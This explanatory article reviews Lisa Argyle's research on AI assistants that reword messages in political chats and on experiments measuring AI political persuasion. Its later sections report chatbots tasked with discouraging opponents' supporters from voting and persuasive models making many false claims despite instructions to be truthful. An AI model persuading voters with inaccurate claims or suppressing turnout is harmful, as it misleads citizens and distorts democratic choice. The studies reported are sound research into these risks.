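# Lisa P. Argyle on AI's promise and risks for democratic deliberation

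## Argyle's work and her idea of a good political conversation

Lisa P. Argyle is a political scientist who studies how people in the United States talk about politics in everyday life, and how artificial intelligence (AI) might improve or damage those conversations. She is an associate professor at Purdue University in Indiana. She trained in political psychology, the study of how people form political attitudes and act on them. Purdue's profile *Lisa Argyle* also lists computational social science among her fields, which uses large-scale computing to study the same questions. She earned her doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2016, according to the notice for her lecture *Artificial Intelligence and the Democratic Discourse* at THE NEW INSTITUTE. After a postdoctoral position at Princeton, she joined Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah in 2018 and later moved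 to Purdue. Since 2023 she has helped lead the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey of American voters.

Language models have been a main subject of Argyle's research since 2020, when OpenAI released the model GPT-3. Most of this work is joint, and her regular co-authors are the political scientists Ethan Busby and Joshua Gubler and the computer scientist David Wingate, all of BYU. The four belong to BYU's Social Science and AI Lab, which looks for constructive uses of AI in civic life and still lists her as a research professor. She told The Daily Universe, BYU's student newspaper, that the group had a "collective hope" of finding ways for these tools to do some good.

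A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a great deal of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Users can give it a task in ordinary language, often with a few worked examples, without retraining it. Because its training text comes from so many people, an LLM can imitate many voices, but it also picks up their biases. Argyle and her co-authors first used this ability to simulate how different groups would answer surveys. In conversation, LLMs are useful because they can reword messages. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) point out in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that software could already spot and remove an insult, but an LLM can also offer the writer a less hostile version.

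### What counts as a good conversation

Argyle's group judges whether a reworded message is better by a standard taken from the theory of deliberative democracy. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson set out that theory in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004). On their account, citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons for the laws they would impose on one another. The reasons must be ones that their recipients can understand and that free and equal people seeking fair terms of cooperation should accept. An appeal to private revelation fails this test because nobody else can assess it. The exchange aims at a decision that binds everyone for a time but stays open to challenge. People may still vote and bargain, as long as they can justify doing so.

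Gutmann and Thompson do not expect this reasoning to end in consensus. In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 1*, they argue that citizens should seek moral agreement where they can and maintain mutual respect where they cannot. This respect is fairly demanding, since it requires citizens to weigh an opponent's position on its merits and not attribute it to bad judgment or bad motives without a specific reason.

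In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) take from this theory the idea of democratic reciprocity, the willingness to let political opponents hold their views and argue for them in public as freely as one wants to do oneself. They say that in its strongest form, reciprocity also includes a sincere effort to engage with the other side's reasons, and openness to persuasion or compromise. They measure it with survey statements such as "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation." These statements measure an attitude towards people who disagree, which is narrower than what Gutmann and Thompson mean by reciprocity, a principle governing the reasons people give.

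Suppose a woman who wants stricter gun laws spends fifteen minutes messaging a man who thinks the current laws are strict enough. She tells him why background checks matter to her. He accurately restates her concern and explains why he distrusts the remedy. Afterwards, each would say that the other listened, and that people on the other side have every right to argue for their view and should be heard. By the standard of Argyle's group, this was a good conversation even though neither person changed their mind.

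Reciprocity also differs from politeness. The same two people could have exchanged courtesies and still left convinced that the other side has no business taking part in the debate. Reciprocity doesn't require warmth either. The woman may go on disliking the man's party, a feeling that political scientists call affective polarisation, and still grant its supporters their say. Argyle and colleagues also distinguish the two, treating reciprocity as a possible precursor to reduced partisan hostility.

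Argyle and colleagues also depart from the way scholars have usually measured deliberation. Studies of face-to-face groups tend to count interruptions, rate the rigour of the arguments and evidence, and note whether the group reached a solution that all its members accepted. The pair in the example might score poorly on these measures, since they settled nothing and perhaps cited nothing. The researchers instead ask participants how far they felt understood and respected by the other person in the chat, and call this conversation quality. This measure suits anonymous typed exchanges between two people, but it doesn't assess whether their reasons were any good, and two people can feel thoroughly understood when both are misinformed.

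Argyle describes a broader ideal in "Political persuasion by artificial intelligence", a 2025 article she wrote alone for *Science*. She borrows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's phrase about the "unforced force of the better argument". Ideally, voters and policymakers should weigh the evidence for a range of views and change their minds accordingly, which requires reliable information about many positions. This is consistent with the 2023 standard, but it suggests (as an inference from the two texts) that reciprocity is one of several conditions for healthy democratic argument, and that truth is a separate one.

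### The argument for a tool

The case that Argyle and colleagues make for putting AI into political chats has five steps, and the support for them is uneven.

1. Democracy needs people to talk across their disagreements. Such talk can help divided groups solve shared problems and avoid violence, and the group holds that hearing the other side does some good even when the disagreement survives.
2. Online, that talk often goes badly or never starts. The 2023 paper's figure for bad behaviour, nearly half of social media users having seen someone act in a mean or cruel way, goes back to a Pew Research Center report of 2012. A more recent Pew survey, which BYU's article *BYU Researchers Explore the Impact of AI on Human Relationships* cites, found that 41% of American adults had experienced online harassment, and one in five had met it because of their political views. Other people stay silent.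 Busby told Nautilus, for its article *AI Can Help Democracy*, that people avoid political discussion because they dislike disagreeing and are unsure how it will go.
3. People who feel understood become readier to respect their opponents. The group draws here on psychological research about close relationships and about relations between social groups, and names three techniques: restating the other person's point, affirming that others may legitimately hold a different view, and using politer wording.
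4. Trained moderators and instructors can teach these techniques, but they reach a tiny fraction of the people who are arguing on any given day. Even someone who has learned the techniques may forget them, or not care to use them, in the heat of the moment.
5. A tool that prompted people to use the same techniques during live conversations, at scale, would therefore be valuable.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. It requires a stranger in a typed argument about guns to soften on feeling understood, as a spouse might, and then to extend that goodwill to millions of people outside the chat. Argyle's group tested this in an October 2022 experiment on gun policy, reported in the 2023 paper. The fifth step also assumes that a prompt from a machine works about as well as a lesson from a person. It also matters that such a tool should not change people's positions. Gubler told BYU that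 AI can improve disagreement and democracy without forcing everyone into the same political views.

The lab has since made a second version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills*. Its researchers describe productive disagreement as a skill that most people lack but can learn with instruction and practice. Programmes that teach it exist but are short of money and staff, so the researchers propose an AI coach and a separate AI agent with which learners can practise heated discussions without risking a real friendship. Unlike a rewording tool, which helps only while it is switched on, coaching would, if it works, leave people better at arguing without software.

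### Whether civility is worth so much

Reformers may overvalue good manners. If the woman who wants stricter gun laws had lost a child in a shooting, her anger would be part of what she has to say. She would lose something by phrasing it more gently, while the man she is chatting with would lose very little. The same holds for whole groups. Kreiss and McGregor, whose review of research on polarisation Argyle's group cites, argue that polarisation can arise when marginalised people claim equal power. On that view, calming a conflict does not always benefit democracy.

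Argyle and colleagues call concerns about an overemphasis on civility "well-founded" and say they chose their measure in response. They ask whether people felt respected and understood, and do not treat a civil tone as the goal. They also say that reciprocity does not require anyone to condone problematic ideas. This seems right as a defence of the measure, because the grieving mother could speak bluntly and the chat would still count as a success if the man showed that he had understood her.

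It is a weaker defence of the tool, since politer wording is one of the three things the tool offers. There are also views to which nobody owes this kind of respect. Gutmann and Thompson distinguish disagreements in which no side can reasonably be rejected from cases such as a call to exclude Black people or Jews from an association, where they want a democracy to uphold equal treatment. The 2023 paper contains no test for telling these apart. That hardly matters for gun law, over which reasonable people differ, but it would matter on a platform that ran the same assistant in every argument, including those in which one person disputes the other's equal standing.

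### Whether talk is the right place to look

Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a broader objection in *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that research on AI and democracy relies far too heavily on one picture of politics, in which fairly disinterested individuals reason their way towards a common view. They mainly criticize citizens' assemblies chosen by lot and the AI systems that might enlarge them. Farrell summarizes the objection in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, saying that this picture of democracy leaves out the politics.

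Farrell and Han argue that real democracies consist of organised groups that compete for power repeatedly. The losers keep taking part because they have a reasonable chance of winning later. People form their views inside families, churches, parties and movements, and learn to compromise there because they will have to deal with one another again. Their best example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that brings together Islamic centres, churches, rural organisers, Black barbershops and some 500 child-care centres. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, ISAIAH's members were on opposite sides. The coalition stayed together, which Farrell and Han attribute to years of regular meetings in which its leaders had practised negotiating their differences. In 2023 it helped to win a broad package of social legislation.

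Some of this criticism does not apply to Argyle. Her group does not look for consensus or propose to replace parties and elections, and it pairs people who disagree. In a 2024 paper, she, Summerfield and others start from several rival conceptions of democracy, including competition between leaders and pressure from interest groups, and observe that all of them depend on language. Farrell and Han think democracy survives only while rivals trust one another to keep following the rules. Argyle and colleagues similarly suggest that people who accept their opponents as legitimate may be more willing to settle conflicts through democratic institutions. Purdue's Molly Scudder, whose earlier work on listening the group draws on, takes a similar middle position in a book with a co-author named White. According to Purdue University's *Political Science News*, they see both conflict and reasoned debate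 as central to democracy.

Another advantage of the tool is that it makes no decisions. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, want LLMs kept well away from formal democratic decision-making but see good uses for them in the informal public sphere, where people seek information and form political communities. A chat assistant for two people arguing about guns belongs in that sphere. Deliberative democracy in Gutmann and Thompson's full sense aims at a binding decision, and they expressly distinguish it from a talk show or a seminar. Such a chat therefore falls short of deliberative democracy and is closer to practice in a habit that deliberative democracy needs.

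Argyle's approach cannot answer the part of the critique about groups and power. Her group's gun-policy experiment paired anonymous individuals for one conversation, in which they had nothing to bargain over and neither was backed by an organisation. Feeling understood by a gun owner gives the woman in the example no more influence over gun law. If Farrell and Han are right that people learn to live with opponents mainly by working alongside them for years, even a very good chat assistant would address only a small part of the problem. Testing that would take a different kind of study, such as one that used the assistant in a coalition, union or local party whose members have to keep dealing with each other.

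## AI that helps opponents talk to each other

In October 2022 Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested a rephrasing assistant in live chats about gun policy. The assistant suggested other ways to word a message before it was sent, and only one of the two people in an assisted chat had it. It ran on GPT-3, which is far weaker than the models of 2026. The survey firm Bovitz recruited a nationally diverse sample of Americans, of whom 1,574 took part. The researchers predicted in advance that people in assisted chats would feel better understood and show more democratic reciprocity towards opponents in general, but that the assistant would not shift anyone's views on guns.

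### One assisted chat, step by step

In an opening survey, respondents said whether US gun laws should be stricter, less strict, or were about right. The platform paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who gave either of the other answers, so an "opponent" could be someone who was content with the law. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure most fully in the study's first preprint, *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics*. About a quarter of the time, the platform could not find someone a partner within about five minutes. Those people are not among the 1,574. Leaving them out does not distort the comparison, because the platform assigned the assistant only after it had matched a pair.

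Take again the woman who wants stricter gun laws and the man who thinks the current ones are strict enough.

1. Each writes a short statement of their position, and both statements appear when the chat opens.
2. The platform decides at random whether the pair will have the assistant and who will get it. About a third of pairs chatted without it. Here the woman gets it, and a brief tutorial shows her how to use it.
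3. The first time she writes a message longer than four words, the platform holds it back and passes it to GPT-3 with the latest turns of the chat.
4. GPT-3 writes three alternatives. One restates the man's point before making hers, one affirms that his view is legitimate (validation), and one only makes her wording politer. Its instructions tell it to keep to what she meant and add no information.
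5. She sees the three in random order next to her own message. She can send one of them, edit any of them, or ignore them and send what she wrote. The man receives only her choice.
6. The window appears again on every other turn she takes. After the fourth time, and one more message from the man, the platform tells them that the chat is complete, though they may carry on. Either of them can leave earlier.

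An invented example shows how the three kinds of rewording differ. Suppose the man has written that background checks only burden people like him, because criminals ignore them. The woman types: "That's just an excuse. Checks stop people who should never have a gun." The assistant might offer her these (also invented):

- Restatement: "So you feel that checks get in the way of honest owners while criminals go around them. I still think they stop people who should never have a gun."
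- Validation: "I can see why you'd resent that, and it's reasonable to worry about it. My view is that checks stop people who should never have a gun."
- Politeness: "I don't agree with that. I think checks stop people who should never have a gun."

The assistant interrupted on a schedule, not in response to hostility, so courteous and rude writers got the same three offers. Afterwards both people answered questions about how understood and respected they had felt, their attitude to people who disagree with them on guns, and gun policy itself.

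### What the assistant changed

GPT-3 suggested 2,742 rewordings, and participants accepted about two-thirds of the time. Of the accepted rewordings, 40% were the politer kind, 30% were restatement and 30% were validation. The university's own report, BYU News' *AI-powered chat assistance elevates online conversation quality, BYU study finds*, mistakenly states that participants accepted all 2,742. Argyle and colleagues report 1,798 acceptances but only 899 original messages that a rewording replaced, exactly half as many, and do not explain the gap. The totals for suggestions and acceptances may both count each event twice, once for each person in the chat. That would make 1,371 prompts, which fits the roughly 1,300 that the study's subgroup sizes imply. The two-thirds rate would hold either way.

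The clearest effects were on the partners, who received the reworded messages. In chats long enough for at least one prompt, partners rated the quality of the chat about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats of similar length did, and their reciprocity was about 2.5 points higher. In chats that reached all four prompts, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. Effects seemed largest where the pair had disagreed most at the start, although the researchers are less sure of that result.

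People who had the assistant themselves did not rate the conversation any better, which is unsurprising, since the rewordings aimed to make the other person feel heard and nobody was doing the same for them. But their reciprocity rose nearly as much as their partners'. The group theorizes that people grant opponents more respect because they feel understood, but these users became more respectful without feeling better understood. Perhaps restating an opponent's view changes the person who restates it, but the experiment could not test that. The users' gain is also less robust than their partners'. In the preprint, which used a related measure of hostility towards opponents, it disappeared under the most conservative analysis of chat length.

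Views on gun policy moved slightly in all the chats, and the researchers found no evidence that they moved further in assisted ones. The policy questions covered topics such as assault-style weapons, large magazines, concealed carry and red flag laws. According to the preprint, the researchers measured how far each person moved in either direction, so shifts towards stricter laws could not cancel out shifts away from them. The result doesn't rule out a very small effect. Busby told Nautilus that the group intended to leave opinions alone. Wingate contrasted the tool with persuasive AI, which he told BYU News was "dangerous and ethically fraught".

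### How far to trust the numbers

A gain of 4 points is modest, though Busby says it is comparable to what other conversation experiments find. The chats also went fairly well without help, with average quality ratings of roughly three-quarters of the maximum or higher. The experiment therefore shows that the assistant can improve a tolerable conversation between paid strangers, but it provides much less evidence about vicious ones on social media.

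Only 698 of the 1,574 participants (44%) had full-length chats. The rest received only part of the treatment or none, because one of the two people left early. The safest analysis compares everyone by random assignment alone, however short their chat. When Argyle and colleagues did this in the preprint, partners still reported better conversations, but the fall in "divisiveness", the preprint's measure of hostility, was not statistically significant. This measure combined ratings of warmth towards each side with statements about understanding and respecting opponents. The published article reports reciprocity instead, so its main result is about willingness to hear opponents out rather than dislike of them.

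The larger effects come from comparing assisted and unassisted chats of the same length. That comparison is fair only if the assistant did not affect who stayed. If the pop-up window irritated impatient people and they quit, the assisted chats that reached four prompts would contain unusually patient people, who might have shown more reciprocity anyway. The researchers checked for this and found that the assistant did not change how long chats lasted, and that the two groups remained demographically similar. They acknowledge in the preprint that the groups might still have differed in ways they had not measured.

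Even if that assumption holds, the rise from 2.5 points to 6 doesn't establish that more prompts do more good. The number of prompts participants received depended on how long they chose to stay, and people who stay for a long argument with a stranger may respond better to courtesy. Nautilus described the study as though the researchers had divided people into groups that received more or less help. Argyle and colleagues suggest that more exposure produces larger effects. They may be right, but showing it would require an experiment that assigned people to different numbers of prompts.

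### What "at scale" means if the effect fades

The researchers contacted the participants again nearly three months later. Four in five responded, and the effects had disappeared. Argyle and colleagues had half expected this, since other brief encounters between opposing groups also tend to need repeating for their effects to last.

A more recent experiment with a different design had a similar result. In September 2025 Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. Participants talked to the AI itself, whereas Argyle's group had used AI to help two humans talk to each other. The researchers varied which party the chatbot appeared to support and whether it agreed with the participant. They measured affective polarisation as the gap, in points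 on a 100-point scale, between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed, one from the other party that unexpectedly agreed narrowed the gap by about 5 points, and one from the participant's own party that disagreed narrowed it by about 3. Participants' own positions did not shift.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of them answered a second survey, and nearly all the differences had vanished. The exception was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own position. Kim and colleagues also tried the combination closest to Argyle's chats, an opponent who disagreed politely. It narrowed the gap by about 3 points at first, but the effect disappeared when they looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.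 They suspect that the civil manner they had built into the chatbot was partly responsible for the narrowing. That would fit Argyle's results, but the explanation is speculative and the finding is fragile.

The 2023 experiment makes a good case that such a tool can scale to a great many conversations cheaply. Busby told Nautilus that the team did not have to train people and have them "sitting on phones" waiting for a conversation to start. But evidence is missing that the benefits add up across a society. A million assisted chats might all go better and still leave the public's attitudes unchanged three months later. Argyle and colleagues call a better conversation a social good in itself, and anyone who agrees will mind less that the effects fade. But their larger hope, that the effects would cascade into other areas of politics, depends on some of those effects lasting.

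People could leave the assistant on. The preprint suggests that repeated use over days and weeks might produce larger effects than a single chat, with diminishing returns at some point. Nobody in the experiment used it more than once, so this is untested. Repeated use could also weaken the effect. If every message in an argument began with "I hear what you're saying", people might stop taking the phrase as a sign that anyone had listened.

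An assistant might also do lasting good by changing whom people keep talking to, even if it does not change how they feel about opponents in general. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, studied 711 people in 80 online sessions. Participants discussed a controversial topic in small groups for four three-minute rounds and could switch groups after each round. Some got message suggestions that argued for their own stance. Others got suggestions that also acknowledged the rest of the group's views and looked for common ground. With the common-ground suggestions, groups became more mixed in opinion, and the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which can run from -1 to 1, fell by 0.135 on average. With the suggestions that only argued for a person's own stance, the correlation did not fall significantly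 more than without assistance, and the groups moved further apart from one another. Few people changed their stance, so the mixing came mostly from people switching groups. However, each session lasted about half an hour, and there was no later follow-up.

### From rewording messages to coaching people

Argyle's group has since turned to teaching. People might keep a skill they have practised even if the benefits of a reworded message disappear. In the coaching project at BYU's Social Science and AI Lab, learners practise arguing with an AI agent, which the researchers also use to test whether the AI coach's lessons have carried over. They intend to measure learners' confidence and ability.

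In 2026 the group presented a paper on this work, *Productive Disagreement as a Skill*, at the Midwest Political Science Association conference. The paper is by Busby, Argyle, Parker Davis, Gubler, Alex Lyman and Wingate, according to the BYU Social Science and AI Lab. The lab's one-line summary describes guided practice as building confidence and reducing conflict, but includes no sample size, comparison group or figures. The coaching project is plausible and the summary is encouraging, but so far the published evidence for the 2023 assistant is far stronger.

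Earlier results hint that such coaching could work, though the evidence is mixed. In the 2023 preprint, once the assistant had first stepped in, even the messages people wrote without accepting a suggestion became less toxic and insulting. Unassisted chats showed no comparable change, so the assistant's effect seems to have extended beyond the suggestions, at least for the rest of the chat. Huq and colleagues similarly found that people who saw conciliatory suggestions wrote more positively in their own words. But when the researchers later replaced the suggestions with a standing on-screen instruction to acknowledge others' points and seek common ground, the groups did not become more mixed. Practice with feedback might still succeed, since it offers much more than a line of text.

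DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* (2026) makes the fullest case for teaching people to deliberate instead of doing the work for them. DemocracyNext works on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people weigh evidence and make recommendations together. It argues that assemblies are valuable partly because they exercise "deliberative muscles", such as reasoning, listening and tolerating conflict, which weaken when people stop using them. It judges tools by a test borrowed from the scientist David Krakauer, which is to take the tool away and see what the person can still do. An abacus passes because someone who has trained on one can still do arithmetic without it. A tool fails if the person's ability declines once the tool is gone. DemocracyNext cites an experiment by Liu and others in which as little as ten minutes of AI help with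 mathematics and reading left people performing worse when the help stopped.

Two of DemocracyNext's examples are close to Argyle's assistant. It objects to AI that turns a participant's rough input into a polished contribution, because the participant has not done the work of dialogue. It also objects to software that softens harsh language before it reaches the recipient, which it calls an "F-bomb translator", because people in an assembly should learn to face difficulty. It accepts that such softening may help in volatile online forums, which is roughly where Argyle's group would use it. The 2023 assistant also intervenes less than either example, since it started from a finished message and let the sender decide what to send.

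*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) takes a more favorable view. It treats the 2023 experiment as evidence that AI can lower barriers to discussion without replacing human reasoning, mainly because the assistant improved how people communicated without changing what they believed. That is a good answer to the charge that the assistant persuades people, but DemocracyNext's worry is that people could keep all their opinions and still lose the ability to express them to an opponent.

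The 2023 experiment cannot settle this, because the follow-up survey measured attitudes and nobody had to hold another conversation without help. The survey found neither benefit nor harm from using the assistant. Huq and colleagues' findings give DemocracyNext some support. People with AI suggestions wrote four or five fewer messages of their own than people without them, and they sent 96% of the suggestions they adopted without changing a word. They handed some of the writing over to the AI, but it is still unknown whether they would then write worse without it.

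Coaching fits DemocracyNext's test much better, and Argyle's group shares its premise that people can train for disagreement. The Constructive Dialogue Institute reaches a similar conclusion in *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills*, a white paper for university leaders. It recommends starting with AI coaches, ahead of AI that mediates discussions or acts as the opponent, because it considers the benefits of coaching the best established and the risks the most manageable.

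Practicing with an AI may teach people to handle an AI rather than a person. The AI does not leave in anger or bring up old family arguments, and learners know that nothing is at stake. *Squat Rack*, a voice-based system from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, is partly meant to test whether skills learned this way carry over to conversations with people. Its users spar with one AI agent and then review the session with another. BYU's design would not show this on its own, because its final test uses an AI agent. A stronger design would randomly assign people to coaching, the rephrasing assistant or neither. A month later, each person would chat unassisted with a human opponent, who would then report how well they felt understood.

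## AI persuasion, manipulation and false information

Argyle has studied the use of LLMs to argue for a position as well as to reword messages. She and her colleagues measured how much AI-written arguments persuade people, and in December 2025 she published her own warning about arguments based on false information.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a standard definition of persuasion from the communication scholars Gass and Seiter, who describe it as intentional, noncoercive influence through language or other symbols. Under this definition, the message does not have to be true. Manipulation is a narrower term for changing someone's attitude by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) recall that the ancient Greeks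 and the American founders feared demagogues who would manipulate the public, but they do not say what separates manipulation from persuasion.

A chatbot that poses as a worried neighbour manipulates people even if every fact it gives them is correct. It is harder to judge a chatbot that is open about what it is but gets some facts wrong. Suppose the woman who wants stricter gun laws talks to a campaign's chatbot that argues the other way. It tells her that it is an AI and whom it works for. The campaign has instructed it to be accurate, but four of the twenty reasons it offers her rest on wrong figures. Nobody set out to deceive her, and the chatbot appealed to her judgment throughout, so by the definitions above this is persuasion. Yet if those four reasons changed her mind, she is about as badly off as if someone had lied to her.

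It is doubtful that an LLM can be sincere or insincere, so any question about intent has to be about the people who run it. A campaign that learned that a fifth of its chatbot's claims were false, and left it running, would be much closer to deception than one that didn't know. (This is an inference from the definitions; Argyle's group does not discuss such a case in the 2025 paper.)

### One generic message does as well as a tailored one

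The paper reports two preregistered experiments from May 2024, meaning the researchers put their predictions and design on record beforehand. In one, 1,862 Americans answered questions about immigration. In the other, 1,819 answered questions about K-12 education (kindergarten through high school), mainly about controversial topics and teachers' own political views in the classroom. GPT-4 then argued against each person's initial position. People who began neutral were supposed to get either side at random, but a programming error in the immigration study gave them all the pro-immigration side.

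The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control condition about board games or to one of four kinds of persuasion:

- a single generic message;
- a single microtargeted message, for which GPT-4 had the person's age, religion, income, occupation, party and other details, with instructions not to mention them;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique that therapists also use, in which GPT-4 added no arguments and asked questions meant to help people talk themselves round.

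Argyle and colleagues expected the effects to grow from the generic message to the microtargeted message to the two kinds of conversation, but they did not. The treatments generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the generic message did roughly as well as the microtargeted one and the direct conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest, with no clear effect on immigration attitudes. Both kinds of conversation also used participants' personal details, so even combining tailoring with interaction did not beat the generic message.

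The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller advantage. The treatments also lasted a few minutes at most, and the researchers say that longer or repeated conversations might work differently.

They also measured democratic reciprocity. GPT-4's arguments brought people closer to their opponents' views but mostly didn't make them more respectful of those opponents, whereas the rephrasing assistant in 2023 had increased respect without changing people's views. Only the two conversational treatments on education increased respect, perhaps because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance in those chats. Reducing disagreement therefore looks like a poor way to produce the respect Argyle's group wants.

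### Argyle's warning

Argyle's article "Political persuasion by artificial intelligence" assesses two much larger studies published in the same week, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*.

1. Democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority.
2. Persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.
3. AI is a very good persuader, shifting attitudes by roughly 10 points, but probably not a superhuman one.
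4. Personalisation adds little.
5. AI persuades mainly by making many checkable claims, each of which goes with a shift of about 0.3 points.
6. Somewhere between 15 and 40% of those claims are probably false, depending on the model.

Argyle therefore sees more danger in dense, often false claims than in AI messages tailored to a voter's weak spots. Her first two premises are about democracy, but the rest are empirical claims that the two studies can check.

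### Whether 10 points is right

The *Science* study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected nearly 77,000 responses from UK adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs and rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The average AI version moved people 9.4 points further than a control group, and the most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 update of GPT-4o, moved them nearly 12. The researchers estimated that combining every feature that increased persuasion would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start. Ten points is a fair summary of the typical result, though a determined persuader could do better.

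It fits the *Nature* study less well. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign for real candidates. According to 404 Media, 2,306 people in the United States took part in August and September 2024. Science in Poland reports that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. On a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, the shift was 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

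Results from the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections fall between these. People who had talked to a candidate's chatbot were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for that candidate than people who had talked to the rival's chatbot, a gap that combines the effects of both chatbots. Canadians' intention to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5 points from before the chat to after it, and their intention to vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7 when his chatbot was free to use facts. So Argyle's figure fits policy questions, but it is two to four times too high for the American presidential race, where most people had presumably made up their minds.

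The American chatbots also had the task of discouraging the other candidate's supporters from voting, which 404 Media calls voter suppression. That is closer to manipulation than praising a candidate is, but Lin and colleagues found no significant drop in those supporters' stated likelihood of voting. The chatbots did raise it slightly, by about 2.5 points, among their own candidate's supporters.

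### Whether AI is still "not superhuman"

Newer experiments have made this part of Argyle's third premise out of date, at least for typed conversations. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), who thank Argyle and Busby for comments, first compared LLMs with ordinary campaign advertising. A chatbot raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. This is weak evidence of "superhuman" persuasion, since the video lasted a minute at most and the chats typically ran to seven turns.

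In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and, when raising money for Save the Children, brought in about 15 pence more than the canvassers from each participant's £1 bonus. Of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, none reliably exceeded the AI average.

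The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead remained about 4 points. It exactly tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers slowed it to human typing speed and cut its replies from nearly 300 words to about 55. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say, with little sign that its individual arguments are better than a champion's.

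Argyle's view that AI persuasion is "probably not superhuman" was reasonable given the evidence in December 2025. It no longer holds for text chats between strangers, where AI now beats the best human persuaders tested. It may still hold for face-to-face conversations, conversations between friends, or comparisons with experienced politicians, which these experiments did not test.

The group's measure of conversation quality relies on people feeling understood, but an AI built to change people's minds can evidently produce that feeling too. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, and limiting the speed and length of its replies made people feel less understood. A high score therefore doesn't rule out that the other party was trying to change people's opinions.

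### Personalisation

Argyle's fourth premise has held up better. In the 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models people's initial views and reasons, and in some versions their demographic and political details. They also trained models on such data. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point, which agrees with the earlier result from Argyle's group.

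*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), by contrast, calls personalisation a decisive factor. It relies on an experiment by Salvi and others with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it cannot show how much the information contributed. Lin and colleagues' experiment in Poland, which switched personalisation off for some participants, gives a better reason for caution. Doing so did not significantly change which candidate people chose, but it made the chatbot for Rafał Trzaskowski less effective at raising his own supporters' stated likelihood of voting. Personalisation may matter more for getting people to vote than for changing their minds, though this is one of many effects the researchers tested.

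The large UK study contradicts Argyle's group on whether conversation persuades more than a single message. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and the gap was 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, longer than those in the group's experiments, and the models were newer. Either difference might explain the disagreement. The group's finding that one good message is enough should probably be limited to short exchanges.

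### Claims, true and false

Argyle's figure of 0.3 points per claim matches the UK study, which gives a margin of error from 0.23 to 0.38. Her range for false claims is also about right. An LLM with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and its scores closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 19% of claims scored 50 or lower. Accuracy depended on the instructions as well as the model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made inaccurate claims 38% of the time when told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 22% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 reached 44% in one experiment.

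Making a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The March 2025 update of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Instructions to tell the truth may not prevent this. The chatbots in the election experiments had been told to stick to facts, yet in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai describe AI persuasion as "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

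However, AI's persuasiveness does not seem to come from false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent its evidence, it was no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the researchers found no advantage from extra false claims after accounting for the total number of claims. Most likely, a model pushed to produce a lot of evidence runs short of accurate claims and adds false ones. If so, developers could in principle remove the false claims without making the model much less persuasive.

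### What a 20-claim message would do

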